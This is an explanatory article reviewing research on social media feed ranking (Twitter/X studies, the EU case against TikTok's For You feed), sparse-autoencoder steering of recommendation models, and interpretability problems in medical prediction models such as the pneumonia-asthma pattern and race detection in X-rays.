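| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
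| Reader wants such posts, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such posts, political only | −0.18 SD |

People slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the time people spent did not match what they said they wanted, at least for politics. The ranked posts made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected ranking to reduce the negative feelings.

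Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten posts each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Choosing the less hostile post whenever two were equally wanted greatly reduced these attacks without showing people more from their own side. Both alternatives drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidate posts might get different results. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

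A newer study compared feeds with what people value in life. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers then estimated which values made such a post more likely to reach the For You feed, and compared this order with each person's own by a rank correlation:

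ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

Someone might rank four values in the order caring, tradition, pleasure, power, while the feed boosts them in the order power, tradition, caring, pleasure. The differences in rank are 2, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares sum to 14. Spearman's rank correlation is then ρ = 1 − (6 × 14)/(4 × 15) = −0.4, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

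On average, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed and −0.15 with the values that the feed boosted. The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second sample, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Ranking boosted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and about protecting nature. These correlations are weak and leave out posts from strangers.

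Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead X's feed to show Democrats more posts they object to. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and X gives predicted replies a high weight, the feed will show them more such posts, which will draw more replies. The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled events from 149 people, and replies were 6.8 per cent of engagement events. If that percentage applies to the labelled events, the data contain only about 65 replies. The researchers say the loop still needs a causal test.

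Stanford HAI reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but this overstates the result because likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern. It also describes a browser extension from the same team that reorders feeds by people's stated values. Epstein told 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that this approach could create echo chambers.

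### Switching ranking off, and on

The studies of Twitter and X described so far show what a feed contains. It is harder to establish whether ranking changes what people believe. In the largest attempt, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

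One explanation is that ranking has little political influence, but critics have offered others. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison was not the usual one. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment could not measure how ranking affects what people write. If politicians and news outlets have learned from ranking to write angrier posts, users who switch to a chronological feed will still see those posts.

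A third explanation is that switching ranking off does not undo the effects of switching it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both changes without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About three quarters had previously used the ranked feed, and the rest had used the chronological one.

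Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed ended with somewhat more conservative views on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

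To see what ranking promotes, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. These are the average shares:

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

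The largest changes were a drop in news and a rise in entertainment. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, but conservative posts gained more from ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone who tries the ranked feed may discover and follow a conservative activist, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed when the person switches back. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already follow such accounts, and would still see their posts after switching it off. Consistent with this explanation, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to ranking than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

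Turning ranking off is like ablating the whole ranker. It shows what ranking adds now, but not how much earlier ranking has already shaped the rest of the system. This makes the Meta result less reassuring than it first seemed, though it doesn't show that Facebook's ranking changed anyone's views.

The positive result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The evidence on accounts followed is weaker still. The researchers could check the follow lists of only 556 people in that group. At the end, 11.7 per cent of those switched to ranking followed a conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed, a difference of roughly ten people. The study also covers only one platform in 2023, and X could have changed its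 ranking during the experiment without telling anyone.

Effects on use also vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (*Counterfactual assessment*, 2026) estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but increases it in about a third of the months studied. The chronological feed also spreads people's attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. An experiment lasting a few weeks could therefore give a different result at another time of year.

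### Whether the model or its users are responsible

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. This changed one feature of the feed, whereas comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many at once. When people saw fewer of these posts, their ratings of their own anger fell by about 5 points and of their sadness by about 4, and both rose by similar amounts when they saw more. The emotional effects had faded by the end of the experiment, and people opened X about as often as before.

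This is good evidence that hostile posts make people angrier, because the researchers moved those posts themselves. It doesn't show why X's own ranker places them where it does. If the feed shows one party's posts more often than another's, for example, a hand-written rule might favour the first party, or the model's predictions of engagement with that party's posts might be too high. The predictions might also be accurate, and the weights might turn a real difference in engagement into higher positions.

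X could distinguish some of these possibilities from its own records. If the ranker predicts a 3 per cent chance of a reply for posts from both parties, but users reply to 3 per cent of one party's posts and 4 per cent of the other's, the model is underestimating replies to the second party's posts. If the predictions are accurate for both, the difference comes from users' behaviour and the weights. But users formed their habits in feeds that earlier rankers arranged, so their behaviour is partly a product of those rankers. Accurate predictions also don't show which properties of a post the model used.

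Changing a weight is a more direct test. After the Epstein study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had known that angry replies led people to see more posts of the same kind. In a post quoted by 404 Media, he said the reply predictor had contributed most to the problem. In July 2026, X gave that predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the boost for people who follow each other adds 15 to the weight rather than multiplying it, so Bier may have been describing the same change loosely. X has not published the measurements behind his claim. If Bier is right, those measurements would support the suspicion about replies far better than 65 observed replies can.

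### The European case against TikTok

A regulator can also act on a feed's effects without being able to read the rule that produces them. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. It is concerned about what it calls the rabbit hole effect, in which the more people watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more such videos TikTok recommends. The repetition can harm vulnerable adults and children even when each video is harmless on its own.

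In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) bases the case on two articles of the Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires platforms like TikTok to assess risks to society, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Neither duty depends on anyone being able to explain why the model recommended a particular video. A platform can count how many similar videos follow the first one and check whether its safeguards reduce that number.

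TikTok's 2025 risk assessment recognises the problem, which it calls "Concentrated Content". It describes "dispersion" models that avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row, but Isola notes that the assessment does not state how much repetition they allow. The assessment also gives one rating to a broad group of risks, so readers can't tell how TikTok judged this one. To support its claim that the remaining risk is medium, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion is meant for videos that don't break the rules, so removals cannot show whether it works.

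Commission officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and, advised by mental health specialists and system designers, examined some 20,000 videos. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) quotes one official as saying the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The officials concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as explaining that the feed prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

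The officials are keeping their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which means outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. TikTok can inspect the file and reply in writing. In a statement carried by The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), it called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform is built and its commitment to safety. It also said it gives people direct and intuitive control over what they see. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

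TikTok has also run its own experiments. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had placed about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

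The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on what people explicitly say they want, make its controls easier to use and test the feed regularly. The experiment by Milli and colleagues gives some support for using stated preferences, but it tested posts on Twitter, not TikTok videos, and people there partly asked for a narrower feed. Someone with an eating disorder may likewise ask for more videos about weight loss. TikTok would therefore have to measure whether the new signals shorten rabbit holes. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 contains a wider rule, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children.

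## Reading the features inside recommendation models

The European Commission's officials tested TikTok's feed without looking inside the model. With access to its parameters, they could also have checked whether it has a feature for videos about sadness and how turning that feature down changes the feed. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on recommendation models using sparse autoencoders, which are added networks that rewrite activations as a few active features. So far they have mostly studied recommendations of films, music and clothes.

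### Numbers learned from behaviour

Matrix factorisation is a simple and common design. It gives every user and every item a short embedding and scores a pair by adding up the products of matching entries, as X's Phoenix does when it searches for posts. The training data is a huge table of users and items that marks what each user watched or bought. The embeddings start out random. Training raises the score of each marked pair a little and lowers the scores of some random unmarked pairs.

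Suppose a user at (1, 0) watched a film at (0.5, 1). The score is 0.5, which the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns into a probability of 0.62. The user watched the film, so the correct value is 1 and the error is 0.38. With a step size of 1, training adds 0.38 times the user's embedding to the film's, which moves the film to (0.88, 1). Films with the same audience therefore move in the same direction. Horror films can end up close together although the model's input never includes the word "horror".

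As with Phoenix's embeddings, the individual numbers don't have to mean anything. In the readable version below, the first number stands for space adventure and the second for romance. The other version rotates every embedding by the same angle.

| | Readable version | Rotated version |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Ben | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Space adventure | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| Romance | (0, 5) | (4, 3) |
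| Ana's score for the space adventure | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Ana's score for the romance | 0 + 5 = 5 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Ben's score for the space adventure | −5 + 0 = −5 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| Ben's score for the romance | 0 + 10 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

### Genres in models that read a viewing history

Sequence models are transformers that take the items a user chose, in order, and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained two of them, GPTRec and BERT4Rec, on film ratings from MovieLens-20M, and also used listening histories from Music4All. The models were not given titles or genres. For GPTRec, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the first layer's 64 output activations. They then labelled features by how strongly each feature's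 activations correlated with each film genre.

The best feature for horror had a correlation of 0.71 with the genre, and the best one for crime only 0.29. The best features averaged 0.44 over 19 genres, compared with 0.20 for the best single neurons. Some features matched categories outside the genre list, such as Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and films from the 1980s. Features matched very broad categories less well. In the music data, one of the original neurons tracked pop better than any feature did.

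The team also tested the labels by setting a feature to a chosen value, rebuilding the layer's activations and running the rest of the model. One user's list was mostly action films and thrillers. When the team set the science fiction feature to 2, several science fiction films appeared on the list. At 5, every film was science fiction, though many were also action films or thrillers. For each of the five genres tested, the genre's share of recommendations across all users rose steadily as the feature's value increased.

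To measure the loss in ranking quality, the team used a score called nDCG. If the item the user chose next is at rank r, the list scores 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. For settings between −2 and 2, nDCG usually fell by less than 10 per cent. For settings below −5 or above 5, it could fall much further.

A probe trained directly on the genre labels steered the recommendations about as well as the autoencoder did, though it did better for children's films and worse for Westerns. Someone who already has labels therefore gains little from the autoencoder, but it can find categories nobody thought to label.

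Where no such list exists, a language model can write the labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for three types of recommender on four public datasets in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Llama 3 described what activates each feature, and the team checked the descriptions by using them to predict activations in new cases. Human experts rated the relevance of the descriptions at an average of 3.89 out of 4. Like probe results, these checks don't show how a feature affects the recommendations.

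### Separate embeddings for users and items

Matrix factorisation poses an extra problem for an autoencoder, because an error in a film's embedding matters only through the users it meets. In the readable version above, an error of 1 in a film's first number changes Ana's score by 2, while the same error in its second number changes it by 1. An ordinary autoencoder treats the two errors as equally bad. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added a term for errors in the scores:

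loss = α × embedding error + β × score error + sparsity penalty

The rebuilt recommendations matched the original ones poorly without the score term, but giving that term too much weight made the features less sparse and harder to interpret.

The team studied matrix factorisation and a variant that computes scores with a small neural network, on MovieLens-1M and the music dataset Last.FM. GPT-4.5 labelled each feature from the items that activated it most. In the matrix factorisation model for films, all of the top 50 items for the comedy and horror features matched the genre, compared with 52 per cent for the crime feature. Another feature followed popularity, and the ten films that activated it most were, on average, in the most popular 4 per cent.

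These percentages need a baseline. The drama feature in the neural variant scored 65 per cent, but dramas make up 47 per cent of the records in the larger MovieLens-20M dataset, so a feature that ignored genre might score fairly well too. The measure also doesn't count the films in a genre that a feature misses. In GPTRec, the best crime feature was active for only 34 per cent of crime films.

Arviv and colleagues also changed an item instead of a user. They turned up a genre feature in Bob Dylan's embedding, which moved him into the top 30 recommendations of people who mainly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. This is good evidence that the features affect the scores. It also shows how a platform could push an item on people it doesn't suit, since Dylan's music had not changed.

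### Turning popularity down

The most detailed steering results concern popularity bias, the tendency to recommend a few popular items too often. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, worked with SASRec, another sequence model. They invented users who had chosen only popular items and others who had chosen only unpopular ones, then compared each feature's activations for the two groups:

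d = (mean for popular − mean for unpopular) ÷ √((variance for popular + variance for unpopular)/2)

If a feature averages 3 for the first group and 1 for the second, with a variance of 1 in both, d is 2. The method, PopSteer, lowers features with a positive d and raises those with a negative one. The largest d gets the largest change, and each change is scaled to the feature's normal variation. As a control, the researchers added random noise to the features instead. These are the results when they changed all 4,096 features:

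| | nDCG | Long-tail coverage | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, unchanged | 0.117 | 49.2% | 0.749 |
| MovieLens-1M, PopSteer | 0.111 | 62.4% | 0.668 |
| MovieLens-1M, noise | 0.111 | 54.9% | 0.739 |
| Last.fm, unchanged | 0.625 | 87.2% | 0.586 |
| Last.fm, PopSteer | 0.604 | 91.5% | 0.483 |
| Last.fm, noise | 0.602 | 86.3% | 0.588 |

The Gini index is 0 when every item appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few items fill all the places. PopSteer lowered it substantially while reducing nDCG by about 5 per cent on MovieLens and 3 per cent on Last.fm. Noise reduced nDCG by about as much but barely changed the Gini index. Long-tail coverage is harder to interpret because the reported figure may not match the definition. Ahmadov and Mansoury define it as the proportion of recommendations that go to unpopular items, but 87 per cent before any steering looks too high for items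 with only about a fifth of all interactions. The figure may instead be the share of unpopular items that appear in at least one list.

*From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) used a stricter control, applying the same changes to randomly chosen features. Choosing the right features clearly mattered on two of the three datasets. On MovieLens-1M, 57 per cent of films appeared in at least five lists with PopSteer, compared with 48 per cent with random features. For beers, the figures were 30 and 24 per cent. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the advantage was only 2 percentage points, and it disappeared when the researchers steered only the features with the largest d.

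Popular films also differ from obscure ones in age, language and genre, so some of these features may respond to those properties rather than popularity. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because a recommendation counts as right only if it matches what the user chose next, which is often something already popular. A user might enjoy an obscure film that was counted as a mistake.

### Knobs that fail

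Not every model responds so well. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, compared two models that compress a user's whole history into an embedding and predict items from it. ELSA does this with simple matrix arithmetic, while MultVAE uses a deeper network and represents each user by a probability distribution. The team labelled features with tags that MovieLens users had written, such as "love story". To steer, they scaled a user's active features to add up to 1 and mixed in the chosen one:

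new features = (1 − α) × old features + α × chosen feature

When α is 0.15, a user with 0.5 on musicals and 0.5 on film noir would get 0.425 on each and 0.15 on love stories. At that setting, ELSA recommended *Titanic* but also *Casablanca* to a real user who liked classic Hollywood. Turning up the David Lynch feature added *Mulholland Drive*.

In MultVAE, the same method failed completely when the team chose the feature that best represented each tag, because many tags shared the same feature. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's. MultVAE's features had looked more selective than ELSA's on one of the team's measures, which compared how narrowly activity for a tag was concentrated. Selectivity was therefore a poor guide to whether the features could control the recommendations.

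*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) reports a weaker effect than its conclusions suggest. The researchers trained a matrix factorisation model on Amazon Fashion purchases, with an embedding of 20 numbers for each item. They then trained a Matryoshka autoencoder to rebuild each embedding from its first five features alone, then from the first ten, and so on up to all 50. This should make early features general and later ones specific. Claude Opus 4.5 gave most of the early features labels as broad as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", but six of the 50 features seemed to represent women's clothing.

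Multiplying those six features by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52. The test covered 50 users with 50 recommendations each, so one percentage point is 25 places out of 2,500. Larger multipliers moved the share further in the expected direction, but the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen features. The effect is small, and most of what determines the share of women's products seems to lie outside these six features, though the researchers present the result as causal confirmation of a controllable gender axis.

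### How much of the model survives

Steering works on a rebuilt version of the activations, so a feature helps explain the original model only if the model behaves similarly with the rebuilt activations. The table shows how much of the original nDCG remained when the researchers rebuilt the activations without steering.

| Model and dataset | Numbers rebuilt | Active features | nDCG kept |
|---|---|---|---|
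| GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 64 | 102 | 98% |
| GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 64 | 29 | 95% |
| GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 64 | 9 | 87% |
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 64 | 36 to 56 | 99.8% |
| SASRec, Yelp | 64 | 36 to 56 | 97.5% |
| ELSA, MovieLens-25M | 1,024 | 32 | 94% |
| ELSA, MovieLens-25M | 1,024 | 8 | 87% |

The highest figures come from autoencoders that use nearly as many active features as there are numbers to rebuild, or more. Rebuilding 64 numbers with 102 active features is not very impressive, and anyone explaining one recommendation would have to read 102 features. ELSA's result with 32 features is more impressive, and a different measure of reconstruction error raised it to 97 per cent. Alfasi and colleagues compared two autoencoders but gave no accuracy for the original model, so their results do not show how much of its accuracy the autoencoders preserved.

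Two equally accurate models also don't necessarily make the same recommendations, since they can be right about different users. Arviv and colleagues compared the recommendation lists directly, which is a better test.

### Features that look clean

Work on language models gives further reasons for caution. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders and found that the features that matter most are often the least clean. They measured a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

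dominance of feature i = zᵢ ÷ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Most evaluations weight every feature equally, so thousands of easily interpreted but rarely important features can hide a few that are hard to interpret and contribute to almost every output.

Tests of labels can hide problems too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common method in which a language model judge uses a feature's label to predict which texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Zhang and Wang point out that if a feature is active on one word in 10,000 and the test words are a random sample, a wrong label can score almost perfectly if the judge predicts "inactive" every time. They instead showed the judge three examples with low, medium and high activation and asked it to rank them. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The judge succeeded 61.8 per cent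 of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in about two thirds of the autoencoders and remained when the researchers changed the judge.

Dominant features also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates, meaning features with closely aligned output directions, as the average active feature. In one example, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" were rarely active together, yet turning up either one made the model more likely to predict "aim". Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

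Something similar could happen in a recommendation model. One feature might respond to horror in the histories of people who watch new releases, and another to horror in the histories of people who prefer old films. Both would get clean labels and high purity scores, but someone who turned down only one would leave much of the taste for horror in place. Sharding might help explain why the six clothing features had so little effect. Their Matryoshka design doesn't rule out such problems, since Zhang and Wang found less interpretable dominant features in Matryoshka autoencoders too. Nobody has yet run these tests on recommendation models. PopSteer's 4,096 features leave much more room for duplicates than the 22 that Arviv and colleagues used for 20 numbers.

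Repeated training is another useful check. Klenitskiy and colleagues averaged five runs because the match between features and genres varied from run to run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders that behave alike may have learned different features.

Researchers also disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are worth using for language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, whose team gave this research lower priority after negative results on practical tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple steering methods. For recommendation models, sparse autoencoders and probes performed about equally in the comparison on GPTRec.

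### Public datasets and live platforms

In published work, companies use sparse representations mostly to save storage, increase speed and raise sales. *The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák et al., 2025), some of whose authors work at the recommendation company Recombee, uses an autoencoder to compress embeddings so that large systems need less memory. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites an online test of such compression in a production system with around 100 million items.

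*SA-RSQ* (2026) describes a one-week trial on 10 per cent of a food-delivery advertising platform's traffic. The paper's sparse representations raised the click rate by 2.5 per cent and the platform's measure of revenue per thousand advertisements by 3.7 per cent. These gains came from the best of several settings, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. None of these papers uses the features to explain why a live system recommended something.

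Sparse embeddings might still make explanations easier. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (2026) builds them into the recommender during training and reports accuracy comparable to ordinary ELSA's. Researchers could study the features the model uses, without the errors of a reconstructed copy, though they would still have to find out what the features mean.

The public datasets are much simpler than a social media feed. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users and 3,417 films, and every film comes with genres. On X, posts go out of date within days, and the ranker predicts dozens of actions for each one. A feature for posts that a viewer will answer angrily would be useful in disputes about feeds, but genre labels don't identify it. Researchers would have to label it by reading posts, then turn it down and see whether angry replies become less common. Old records can't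 show how people would respond to the changed feed, so this test needs live users and the platform's cooperation.

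## Prediction models in medicine

Medical prediction models learn from the records of patients whom doctors had already treated, and those records don't show what would have happened without the treatment. This gap has more serious consequences in medicine than in recommendation systems.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models.

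The project compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the networks led by about 0.02.

Researchers on the project also tested a system that learned readable if-then rules. It was less accurate, but it learned an alarming rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

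The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It too had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

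Nobody showed directly that the networks had learned the asthma rule, though it is a reasonable inference. Researchers could have checked by running each patient's record through a network twice, once with asthma marked as present and once as absent, and comparing the predictions. However, this method finds only the patterns that someone thinks to test.

### How an additive model displays its rule

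Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the dataset on which the networks' lead had been small. It has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died, and 46 inputs such as age, temperature and blood tests. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points a patient receives for one input. Logistic regression allows only straight lines, whereas the additive model learns the shape from the data. Each fᵢⱼ gives points for a combination of two inputs, which a reader can view as a heat map. Training fits the single curves first, then finds pairs that explain the remaining errors. The finished model had 46 curves and 10 pairs.

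The table shows the sum for an 86-year-old patient with asthma and a temperature above 41.5 °C, for whom all other terms are zero. The points for age and fever follow the published model. The asthma value is invented, because the paper shows it only as a graph.

| Term | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (10% risk) | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
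| Temperature above 41.5 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.55 |
| Probability of death, 1/(1 + e^(−total)) | 24% | 30% | 37% |

A doctor can see the negative number for asthma and edit it without changing the rest of the model. The curves also showed two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower risk too, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, which means the model was partly predicting from the doctors' own judgements.

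Editing a curve has limits because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, its shape depends on the model's other inputs. The vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example has the same problem. If someone deletes asthma and retrains the model, the curve for chronic lung disease may absorb part of asthma's effect.

A more basic objection is that the model had the wrong target. The asthma rule is correct as a prediction of who dies under standard care, which is what the data can show, but doctors deciding whom to admit need to know who would die without admission. Treatment affects everyone's outcome in the records, not only that of people with asthma, so correcting the curves that look odd fixes only the errors an expert happens to notice. Still, people found the problem because they could read the model. Measuring accuracy on held-out patients could not have revealed it, because their records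 contained the same effect of intensive care.

### Race in X-rays

Doctors understood the pneumonia pattern as soon as they saw it, but nobody has fully explained the one that Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks could also do this on images from other hospitals.

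The researchers then tested possible explanations. For most of them, they predicted race from the suspected cause alone, without the image:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.65 at best |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the networks did from images. To test whether the networks relied on bone density, which differs on average between Black and White patients, the team capped the brightness of the X-rays at 60 per cent and retrained the networks. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also still predicted race well.

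The signal appears in many parts of the image and at more than one level of detail. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, although the filtered images no longer looked like X-rays. It also stayed high at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels. When they divided the image into nine squares, removing any one made little difference. They somewhat overstate how well single squares did, reporting that one was usually almost as good as the whole image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives AUCs of about 0.87 for squares in the top row, 0.81 in the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 in the bottom row, compared with about 0.91 when any one square was removed.

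Later work has partly explained how models predict race from medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes a 2023 study that predicted race from the greyscale histogram alone, which records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are. It also cites *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) as evidence that technical settings affect the prediction, especially the direction from which the machine takes the image. The 2024 study also found that reducing the influence of these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias.

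*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found, by contrast, that networks using heart ultrasound predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but predicted race less well, and the race predictions generalised poorly. It traced those predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The X-ray signal may likewise combine several weak clues about the patient and the procedure, but nobody has shown how a network combines them.

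### Whether diagnostic models use race

Networks trained only to detect disease also contain information about patients' race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of one such network, and it predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.86. This result does not show whether the network uses the information for its diagnoses. The question matters in practice because the American regulator had approved 671 AI-enabled radiology devices by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

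Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models with different settings. They measured how often each model missed disease in different demographic groups, and how well a probe could predict a patient's group from the model's activations. For several diseases and groups, models that contained more demographic information had larger gaps in missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82. Other differences between the models could explain these correlations. But training methods designed to correct demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy, which is better evidence that the demographic information contributes to them.

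The improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic group, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. One model trained at Stanford wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate there, but on images from Boston that error rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

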